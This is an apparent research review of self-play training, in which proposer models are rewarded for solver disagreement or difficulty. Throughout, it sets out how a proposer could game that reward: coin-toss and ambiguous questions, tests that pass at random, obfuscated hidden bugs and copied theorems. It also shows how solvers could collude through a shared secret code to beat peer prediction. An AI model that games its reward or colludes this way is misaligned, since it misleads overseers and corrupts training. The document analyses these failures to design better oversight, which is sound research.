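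For the coin toss, the majority of each solver's ten guesses is equally likely to be heads or tails, assuming the solver breaks ties at random. All three majorities match a quarter of the time, which scores 0. Otherwise they split two to one, which scores 0.58, so the average score is about 0.43. Taking plurality answers therefore removes nearly all of the reward for the true claim but leaves a large one for the coin toss. Under Selvendran and Zhang's full formula, which adds the solvers' pooled uncertainty, the coin toss would score about 0.65 and the true claim about 0.10, before any repetition penalty.

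More attempts wouldn't settle the matter. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) analyses votes using a quantity called the truth margin:

Δ = p̄ − κ(1 − p̄)

Here p̄ is the solvers' average accuracy, and κ is the share of their wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. Plurality voting favours the right answer if the margin is positive and a wrong one if it is negative. A yes-or-no claim has only one wrong answer, so κ is 1. The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the true claim and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the coin. With a margin of zero, the majority is as random after a thousand attempts as after ten.

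A bias that all the solvers share would lower the coin's disagreement score more. If each solver answers "heads" 70% of the time, their majorities usually match and the average score drops to about 0.15. The proposer could then look for a question on which the solvers don't all favour the same answer.

A better reply is to ask the solvers for probabilities. Research on curiosity in reinforcement learning has a version of this difficulty, called the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for encountering things it failed to predict can get stuck in front of a television showing random images, because it never learns to predict them. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to confusing uncertainty that more experience can reduce with randomness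 that more experience can't reduce.

One proposed solution was to reward disagreement. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trained several predictors and rewarded the agent for differences between their predictions. In a test with random outcomes, the reward fell almost to zero once the agent had seen enough examples. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) also uses a bonus that vanishes as the predictors converge on the same expectation, even if they still can't predict individual outcomes.

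If all solvers report 0.5 for the coin, the variance is zero, so this fix should work there too. It fails when each solver has to answer "heads" or "tails". It also doesn't help with the ambiguous claim if each solver is sure of its own reading, because half will report 1 and half will report 0, and the variance will be 0.25 again.

### A proposer that sets its own solve rate

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, analyse what a very capable proposer could do when rewarded for difficulty. In their system, one language model is both proposer and solver. As the proposer, it breaks a working program and supplies tests that a correct repair must pass. As the solver, it tries to repair the program. The reward depends on the solve rate, which is measured by running tests, so the system has a form of check that a panel of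 voters lacks.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its eight attempts, the proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic consistency checks
- −0.8 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The harder the bug, the higher the reward, as long as at least one attempt succeeds. The proposer can't control exactly how many do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the average reward for a valid bug works out as

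1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.09 |

Wei, Sun and colleagues put the best target for the solver's success rate at around 0.2. The formula gives about 0.26, but the curve is fairly flat there, so the difference hardly matters. The proposer therefore does best when the solver fails roughly 75% to 80% of the time.

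The proposer is meant to reach the target solve rate by finding bugs of the right difficulty and replacing them as the solver improves. With enough freedom, it could instead set the solve rate directly. The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random with the desired probability, whatever the solver does. If the designers require a test to always give the same result for the same code, the proposer can use the text of the repaired program to generate a random-looking number that decides whether the test passes. Two different repairs then still get unrelated results. If the designers also require the original program to pass, the proposer can add an exception for it.

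Even when the tests are fixed in advance, the proposer can put the random failure in the program itself and rewrite the rest of the code so confusingly that the solver can't find it. Wei, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could spoil it by doing even worse. But the solver has no incentive to do that, so its best response is to leave the program alone. It stops learning because its success no longer depends on anything it does. The coin toss has the same effect in a vote-based protocol, without any code.

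A proposer can also do without trick questions by finding one setting that controls difficulty and repeatedly adjusting it, which the paper calls tunnel vision. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can lengthen the numbers whenever the solver gets better. Or it can join several ordinary tasks and count the attempt as a success only if all of them are right. A solver that completes each task 80% of the time will complete six in a row about 26% of the time. If it improves to 90%, the proposer can join 13 tasks to bring the success rate back to about 25%.

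Each of these questions has a definite, checkable answer. The solver still stops learning eventually, because it practises only one kind of task and can't keep improving at it forever, while the proposer continues to receive close to the maximum reward.

This analysis is partly proof and partly conjecture. The best target follows from the reward formula, and the random test works if the rules permit it. The claim that a proposer could always hide a bug well enough is an assumption. Whether a model trained this way would discover any of these strategies is a separate question.

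### Useful practice and true claims

*R-Zero* and similar methods use disagreement to find questions worth practising, not to find the truth, and a question can be worth practising whatever its answer is. For example, testing the false claim that 8,633 is prime is reasonable practice, while testing the true claim that 2 + 2 = 4 is no use to a solver that can already add.

The symmetry between a claim and its negation is harmless when *R-Zero* is used as a source of exercises, because a solver learns as much from asking whether 8,633 is prime as from asking whether it isn't. The symmetry is a problem if we treat the disagreement score as evidence about a claim, for instance by rewarding Bob more for his lemma because the solvers disagree about it.

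A question that divides the solvers, or that they often fail, isn't necessarily useful. Two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, so *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer for tasks that would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to a set of reference problems. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised average scores by 1.5 points on programming and 2.7 on mathematics, compared with a reward based only on difficulty. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the three runs with the new reward varied by about as much. Both methods used a program to check solutions, so checking alone can't account for the improvement in programming.

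The proposer learned to exploit this reward as well. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see its reference theorem. After 75 iterations, 96% of the problems that qualified for the reward were close copies of that theorem, many with only the names changed. Under the plain difficulty reward, such copies had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by reducing the reward for similar wording.

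### Rejecting bad questions

Solvers or a separate program could reject defective questions before anyone gets a reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this filtering matters. A proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and a solver predicts the output. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times.

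They ran the experiment both with rewards based on the true outputs and with rewards based on the models' own answers. They also repeated it in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives the solver's accuracy as a percentage.

| Basis of both players' rewards | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14 | 53 |
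| True outputs | On | 71 | 61 |
| Models' own answers | On | 67 | 60 |
| True outputs | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Models' own answers | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

Even rewards that never used the true outputs worked well with the filter. Without it, the solver lost almost all of its ability in Python, even when its reward depended on the true outputs. Pu and colleagues found that the proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output depended on incidental details such as random ordering or how decimals are displayed. Such programs are impossible in the artificial language, where the solver rewarded based on true outputs stayed close to its starting accuracy.

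This comparison is good evidence that ambiguous questions can ruin a solver, but weaker evidence about why the proposer wrote them. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, not a disagreement score, and it would probably have written some ambiguous programs without any reward for them.

When the models relied on their own answers, accuracy in Python was still 65% with a filter that let through 20% of the programs that should have failed, but it fell to 0.4% when the filter let through 40%. This is encouraging where a fairly reliable filter is available. But this filter works by running a program, which can't be done with a claim like Lemma 23.8. If other language models decide which claims are well posed, Bob can still benefit from defects they overlook.

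Filtering out invalid questions also doesn't guarantee that the rest are sensible. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a solver on theorems in Lean, which checks every proof. The proposer was rewarded for a problem only if the solver proved it at least once, so false or meaningless statements earned no reward. It learned to write convoluted problems instead. By the end of a long run with a reward based only on the solve rate, more than 80% of its problems had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

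The damage was smaller than these figures suggest. The solver still proved more of the original theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding a third copy of the model to mark down messy or irrelevant problems raised the projected final success rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%. With or without the third copy, the proposer always saw an unsolved theorem and had to write a related problem. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the theorem and the third copy, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although the solver had plenty of difficult problems to practise on.

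Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also describe artificially complex theorems as a problem researchers have met in practice. In both cases, researchers observed proposers drifting towards difficulty for its own sake. The reward did not come from disagreement between different solvers in either case, so applying the result to a panel is an inference.

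### Whether training would find the exploit

Models may never discover an exploit that exists in their reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues make this point about their own analysis, and suggest that even a superintelligent proposer might not design the best strategy if it didn't know what game it was playing. In their experiment, the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two software repair tests over 150 training steps.

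They also removed the solve rate from the proposer's reward, leaving only whether the bug passed the consistency checks, and the results were almost as good. They attribute this to the solve rate being a single noisy number, which gives the proposer too little information to learn what makes a bug hard. If so, the proposer was unlikely to exploit the solve rate, but the solve rate also did very little to improve the questions.

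Other proposers have also responded to their rewards. The disagreement score that Selvendran and Zhang used rose within eight batches, but nobody knows whether harder or vaguer questions caused the rise. The proposer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment changed much more slowly, and its problems became conspicuously convoluted only after about four million generated outputs. They ran their experiment for much longer than earlier work to study how self-play scales, and they say they saw the decline only because of those longer runs. A clean result after one iteration, or 150 steps, therefore gives limited reassurance about longer training.

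Designers can also penalise the proposer for moving too far from the original model. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) does this partly to stop the proposer from producing meaningless strings that confuse the solver. The penalty should work against gibberish, but it is less likely to work against fluent but ambiguous questions, because an ordinary language model already writes those by accident.

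Ambiguity may be the most realistic route to the exploit. A test that uses a program's own text to generate random results is elaborate, and a proposer would have to invent it before training could reward it, but a proposer can write an ambiguous question by accident. The proposer that Chen and colleagues trained left out how to round an uneven division, and nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate. If such questions divide the solvers more often than clear ones do, reinforcement learning will make them more common, whether or not the proposer can identify why they are rewarded.

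## Ways to tie the reward back to truth

If a reward depends only on the solvers' votes, it can't distinguish Bob's claim from its negation. Any repair must therefore add something besides the votes, such as a person who checks one alleged mistake or a program that runs the answer. The repairs differ in what they add and in what happens when the addition is wrong or missing.

### Making the proposer answer its own question

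Critique-resilient benchmarking, the protocol in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, deals most directly with ambiguous questions. It was designed to rank models, not to train them, but its rules could also serve as a reward. A round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a question and its own answer.
2. Every other model looks for faults in both. If a critic shows that the question is ill-posed or the answer is wrong, the protocol drops the question.
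3. Another model, the answerer, tries the question. If it gives up, the proposer wins.
4. The proposer either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or names a specific fault in it.
5. Judges decide whether the fault is real. If it is, the proposer wins, and if it isn't, the answerer wins.

A critic has to support its vote against an answer with a witness, which is something small that a judge can check, such as a counterexample to a lemma. For the claim that there are eight whole numbers between 1 and 10, the witness would be the two readings of "between", which give counts of eight and ten. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check in a reasonable time.

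An answer counts as correct if no critic proves a fault in it. The paper acknowledges that this standard is weaker than truth, because it depends on the critics, the judges and the time they have. When a fault is disputed, each side gets up to five turns, and then the models not involved vote on it. If the vote is not unanimous, a person with at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science decides.

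The experiment used eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in total. The other seven models could try each question, which gave 2,464 possible answers, and 1,897 remained after the protocol dropped faulty questions. The answerers won 1,226 of these contests and the proposers won 671. People had to rule on only 61 claims.

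A statistical model turns the wins and losses into scores:

Pr(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the proposer's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the proposer's usual ones. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answerer has a 73% chance of winning. If δ is 1 instead, the chance falls to 50%. Nobody has to supply an answer key or label the questions by difficulty.

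The answering scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as three mathematics competitions did, with rank correlations of 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025 (1 means an identical order). On questions held out from the fit, the scores predicted the winner 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a baseline that doesn't use the models' identities.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models fall into four strong ones and four much weaker ones. A ranking that separated these two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. The experiment shows that the protocol can distinguish GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5, but provides less evidence about whether the protocol can distinguish models of similar ability.

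### An easy question or a missed mistake

The scores for answering and proposing had a correlation of 0.69, so models that answer well tend to propose well too. But Llama 4 Maverick ranked higher as an answerer than as a proposer, and GPT-4o ranked higher as a proposer.

The researchers also considered giving each model a separate score for criticism, but the results weren't enough to estimate one. Suppose an answerer wins 90% of its contests with a certain proposer. The questions may be easy, with the answerer getting 90% of them right and the proposer catching every mistake. Or they may be hard, with the answerer getting only half of them right and the proposer missing four out of five mistakes. The answerer would still win 90% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). Both cases produce the same wins and losses, so α has to measure writing questions and finding mistakes together.

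Disagreement among critics could help here. If GPT-5.2 finds a real mistake in an answer that GPT-3.5 accepted, the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference, because both critics read the same answer. The disagreement would be evidence about the critics, but only after someone had checked the alleged mistake. The paper leaves this extension to future work.

To test the critics, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of its critiques. The paper concludes that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the reported F1 scores are almost exactly what they would be if the test contained no cases in which both models found nothing wrong. The test therefore seems to show that the objections a model raises are usually valid, but it provides little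 evidence about how many mistakes a model overlooks.

Another check took answers that had survived criticism and compared pairs that addressed the same question. In 160 of the 3,779 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Answers from the four strongest models almost never contradicted each other, which could be because those models were right or because they made the same mistakes.

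### What happens to the dropped questions

The protocol dropped 81 of the 352 questions, and the four weaker models wrote all 81. GPT-3.5 had up to five attempts in each of the 44 fields but produced a valid question in only eight. Its score as a proposer is therefore based only on those eight questions and does not reflect how often it wrote invalid ones.

The rules also drop any dispute that the judges can't resolve. This made no difference here, since each of the 271 remaining questions has a result for all seven answerers. It could matter a lot with harder questions, because the disputes that people can't settle will often be about the most difficult claims. A dispute over Lemma 23.8, for example, might be dropped. The scores would then increasingly reflect performance on the claims that people can still follow.

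If the protocol were used for training, the proposer's incentive to write ambiguous questions would depend on whether a question that critics reject earns zero or doesn't count. Suppose critics catch 80% of a proposer's ambiguous questions, and the answerer always loses on the rest. If rejected questions earn zero, the proposer wins 20% of the time, less than the 35% that proposers averaged in the experiment. If rejected questions don't count and the proposer can try again, it wins every contest that counts. With five attempts, it would get at least one ambiguous question past the critics 67% of the time. A training reward should therefore count rejected questions against the proposer.

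### Paying only for what another solver can do

A proposer can also make the solver fail by writing impossible tasks. PAIRED, a 2020 method by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues that *CompassPlay* cites as an example of rewarding regret, addresses this with two solvers, a protagonist that the designers want to train and an antagonist on the proposer's side. The proposer's reward is the antagonist's result minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret, or how much better it could have done.

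The table applies this reward to four invented tasks, with the solve rate as the result.

| Task | Antagonist's solve rate | Protagonist's solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hard but possible | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The coin toss earns the proposer nothing on average because neither solver can predict it. But this depends on how the designers measure the antagonist's ability. If they take its best result in ten attempts, it will almost certainly guess correctly at least once and score 1. The protagonist's average is still 0.5, so the proposer would earn about 0.5.

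Regret can also reward ambiguous problems. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers are between 1 and 10, and the answer key lists eight. If the antagonist always excludes the endpoints and the protagonist always includes them, only the antagonist is marked correct, and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1. A worthwhile problem that neither solver can do yet earns nothing. The solve rates also require a trusted check. If the designers replaced it with the antagonist's answer, the proposer would again earn reward for disagreement between two models.

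### When random outcomes stop paying

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* keeps the reward for disagreement but trains the predictors on what actually happens. Suppose several predictors each estimate a fair coin's chance of heads as the share of heads in n tosses. The variance of such an estimate is 0.25/n, which falls from 0.25 after one toss to 0.025 after ten and 0.0025 after a hundred. An agent rewarded with this variance therefore soon has little reason to keep watching the coin.

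This works only if the predictors report probabilities rather than guesses and recognise the next coin as similar to the last one. A proposer that invents a new kind of random event every time could keep them from learning the probabilities, since they would begin each event with few relevant observations.

Most importantly, someone or something has to reveal whether the claims are true. An agent exploring a maze finds out what is behind a door by opening it, but a solver that judges Lemma 23.8 gets no such feedback. If the solvers train on a pseudo-label instead, their disagreement may still disappear, but they would be converging on the most popular answer. A fall in disagreement is evidence of learning only if the solvers trained on a signal that didn't come from their own answers.

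### Paying for progress on trusted problems

*CompassPlay* starts with a small set of problems with known answers and rewards tasks that should help the solver with them. Training changes a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error on an example. This direction comes from the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. If g is the gradient for the proposed task and g_ref is the gradient for the known problems, one small training step of size η on the task lowers the error on the known problems by about

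η × ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. A positive value means that the task pushes the solver in a useful direction.

This value also grows with the length of g, so a task could score highly just by producing a large gradient. Suppose there are only two parameters, with g_ref = (1, 0) and g = (3, 4). The value in the brackets is 3. If g doubles to (6, 8), the value doubles to 6, although the direction is the same. *CompassPlay* therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0.6 for both versions of g.

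The proposer earns this reward only when a task has a verified solution and the solver succeeds in some but not all of its attempts. The main experiment used programming tasks, which a program could check. The reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with known answers, which the proposer never saw. The table gives average test scores, including those for a version that trained the solver but gave the proposer no reward of its own.

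| Training | Programming (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Proposer rewarded for alignment | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Most of the improvement came from training the solver. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty added about two points in programming and nothing in mathematics, although the figures for training only the solver come from a single run.

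Part of the alignment reward's advantage came from extra computation, since calculating the gradients takes time. After about 69 hours of processor time, it led the difficulty reward by only 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. It still needed far less computation than training a copy of the solver on each group of tasks and measuring the improvement. The researchers' version of that method took 109 processor-hours for 20 steps, while *CompassPlay* took 95 for 200.

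In the theorem-proving experiment, where the proposer had learned to copy its reference theorem, the reward that penalized similar wording reached the difficulty reward's final result with 40% less processor time. The final totals were close, though, at 2,031 and 2,010 of the 3,323 theorems, and each method was run only once. Rewarding unfamiliar wording alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradients contributed something.

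This reward depends on the choice of reference problems as well as on the check. Thirty-two mathematics problems can show whether a task should help with similar mathematics, but not whether a new claim in medicine is true. A task that teaches a valuable but unrelated skill may also receive very little reward.

### Paying solvers to report what they think

The repairs so far change the proposer's reward, but disagreement is also less informative if the solvers have no reason to answer honestly. Peer prediction, a method from economics, pays people for reports that nobody can verify, and pays them more if their report helps predict what someone else will report.

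Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted this method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). A model called the expert estimates the probability of one solver's answer, then estimates it again after seeing another solver's answer. The second solver, called the source, receives

log Pr(other answer | source's answer) − log Pr(other answer)

Suppose each of two solvers privately judges a claim true half the time. Whichever way one judges, the other agrees 80% of the time. If the expert knows this, a source receives log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when its report matches the other solver's, and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, when it doesn't. The table shows the source's average payoff when it judges the claim true and the other solver is honest.

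| Source's report | Chance of a match | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (honest) | 80% | 0.19 |
| A random guess | 50% | −0.22 |
| "False" (a lie) | 20% | −0.64 |

Honest answers score highest here, even though nobody knows whether the claim is true. Solvers who answer by coin toss score zero. One solver's answer doesn't help predict another's, so both probabilities are 0.5 and their logarithms cancel.

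The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, works without an expert. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate score. If 40% of a group answers "false" when everyone predicted 25%, each person who gave that answer scores log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for it. This can favour a well-informed minority, because people who know that a belief is a common misconception expect to be outnumbered, while those who hold it may not expect much dissent.

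Both methods also have equilibria in which the answers carry no information. If every solver always answers "true" and everyone expects this, the answer is no more common than predicted and nobody learns anything from it. The payoff is log(1/1), or zero, and a single solver can't raise it by answering honestly. The label-swapping scheme that Kong and Schoenebeck discuss also gives the same payoff as honesty if the expert knows about it.

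Qiu and colleagues cite a theorem that no equilibrium gives solvers a higher reward than honest reporting. It assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about how the answers are related, and that each solver's report depends only on its private judgement. A second theorem allows for different beliefs if there are enough solvers and experts from the same population. Neither theorem covers solvers that work together.

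In the example, if the expert keeps its old estimates while both solvers start answering "true" every time, each solver earns 0.47 instead of an average of 0.19. They could earn more by basing their answers on a shared secret code that produces "true" and "false" equally often. Once the expert learned that their answers always matched, but not how to predict the code, each solver would earn log(1/0.5), or 0.69.

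In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters, and the scores never used the correct answers. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed, and it worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

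In other tests, the researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. They measured how well each copy's score predicted which instruction it had received. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked even when the model was more than 100 times the judge's size.

These results are promising for weak supervision, but the training experiment favoured any method based on agreement. Only one of the four copies that supplied answers was told to deceive, so there were usually three honest copies to contradict it. The main comparison was with a model acting as judge, so it doesn't show how much peer prediction adds to a simple majority vote. The copies also couldn't learn to collude, because the training used a fixed set of scored answers. And peer prediction at best reveals what solvers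 believe. If they all sincerely hold the same misconception, it rewards them for reporting it.

### Random audits

An overseer who can afford a few reliable checks can use them to deter bad claims as well as to find them. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow this idea from the economics of crime, where a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance and cost of being caught. In their model, honesty pays when

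p × (r_A − r_M) − Ω > 0

where p is the chance of an audit, r_A is the reward for passing it, r_M is the usually negative reward for failing it, and Ω is the gain from misbehaving.

In the earlier example with a large panel, a true claim earned Bob 0.09 and an ambiguous one earned 0.25, so Ω is 0.16. Rare audits can outweigh that gain if the penalty for failing is large enough. If the overseer audits 5% of Bob's claims at random, the difference in reward between passing and failing has to exceed 0.16/0.05, or 3.2. If the overseer audits 20%, it has to exceed 0.8.

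This assumes that the audit is always right. If it catches only 80% of bad claims and wrongly fails 20% of good ones, the penalty's effect is proportional to the 60-point difference between those rates. With 5% of claims audited, the required difference in reward rises from 3.2 to about 5.3. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for a related problem but leaves noisy or partial verification to future work. Such verification matters most for a claim like Lemma 23.8, where the audit might itself be an AI debate.

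Agarwal and colleagues study a harder version, in which a second model learns when to call for an audit. Suppose this auditor earns 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses another 0.5 for accusing an honest solver. Auditing raises its expected reward only if the solver is honest less than (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5), or 60%, of the time. If the solver is honest more often than that, the auditor earns more by not auditing, and the solver can start misbehaving again.

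At the equilibrium, the solver is honest 60% of the time. The auditor's rewards alone determine that rate, so a larger penalty for the solver only reduces how often the auditor has to check. The equilibrium also isn't generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues add a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. With a seven-billion-parameter model that writes code, they report 52% fewer hallucinated solutions than their best baselines. On a separate programming test, they report 32% fewer than with fixed rewards.

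Fixing the audit rate prevents audits from lapsing when the auditor loses interest, but the overseer must still choose which claims to audit. Auditing only disputed claims makes sense if the aim is to stop Bob from profiting from ambiguity, since those claims earn him the most, but it would never catch a mistake on which all the solvers agree. Some audits should therefore cover unanimous claims chosen at random. If 1% of unanimous claims are false, 300 reliable checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

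### Does honesty pay more?

All these rewards can face the same test: would an agent earn more by arguing for the true answer than for the false one? Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference,

log p_true − log p_false

where p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent has argued for that one instead. If a truthful agent convinces the judge to 0.8 and a lying agent convinces the judge to 0.6, the difference is 0.29. A positive number means that honesty pays more.

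They object to measuring the judge's accuracy instead because a useless protocol can do well on it. Suppose the judge believes whatever the agent chooses to argue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be right just as often. But a lie would be equally convincing, so the score difference is log 1 − log 1, or zero. The accuracy would come entirely from the model's existing honesty, and training on the judge's verdicts would do nothing to preserve that honesty.

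For the experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told stronger models to argue for the right or wrong answer to 100 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o mini acted as the judge. They used squared errors instead of logarithms, which puts the difference on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone, agent scored on agreement | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
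| Judge questions one adviser (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but the judge could already solve most of these problems, so debate added less than 0.2 to what the judge achieved alone. The more useful finding is that questioning a single adviser greatly reduced the advantage of honesty, seemingly because the conversation gave a dishonest adviser more chances to mislead the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie for reward, which they acknowledge may not be true.

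A reward for disagreement fails this test, and no experiment is needed to show it. A claim and its negation earn the same reward, so the difference between their rewards is exactly zero. Adding an audit makes the difference positive, but only if the audit is more likely to fail the false claim than the true one.

Even if honesty has a positive average advantage, that isn't enough when a proposer is involved. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at the worst cases, because a powerful system might need only one success to do serious damage. A proposer makes the worst case more likely because it chooses the questions. If honesty has an advantage of 1 on 99 questions and a disadvantage of 2 on the last one, the average is still 0.97, but Bob can learn to ask only the last one.
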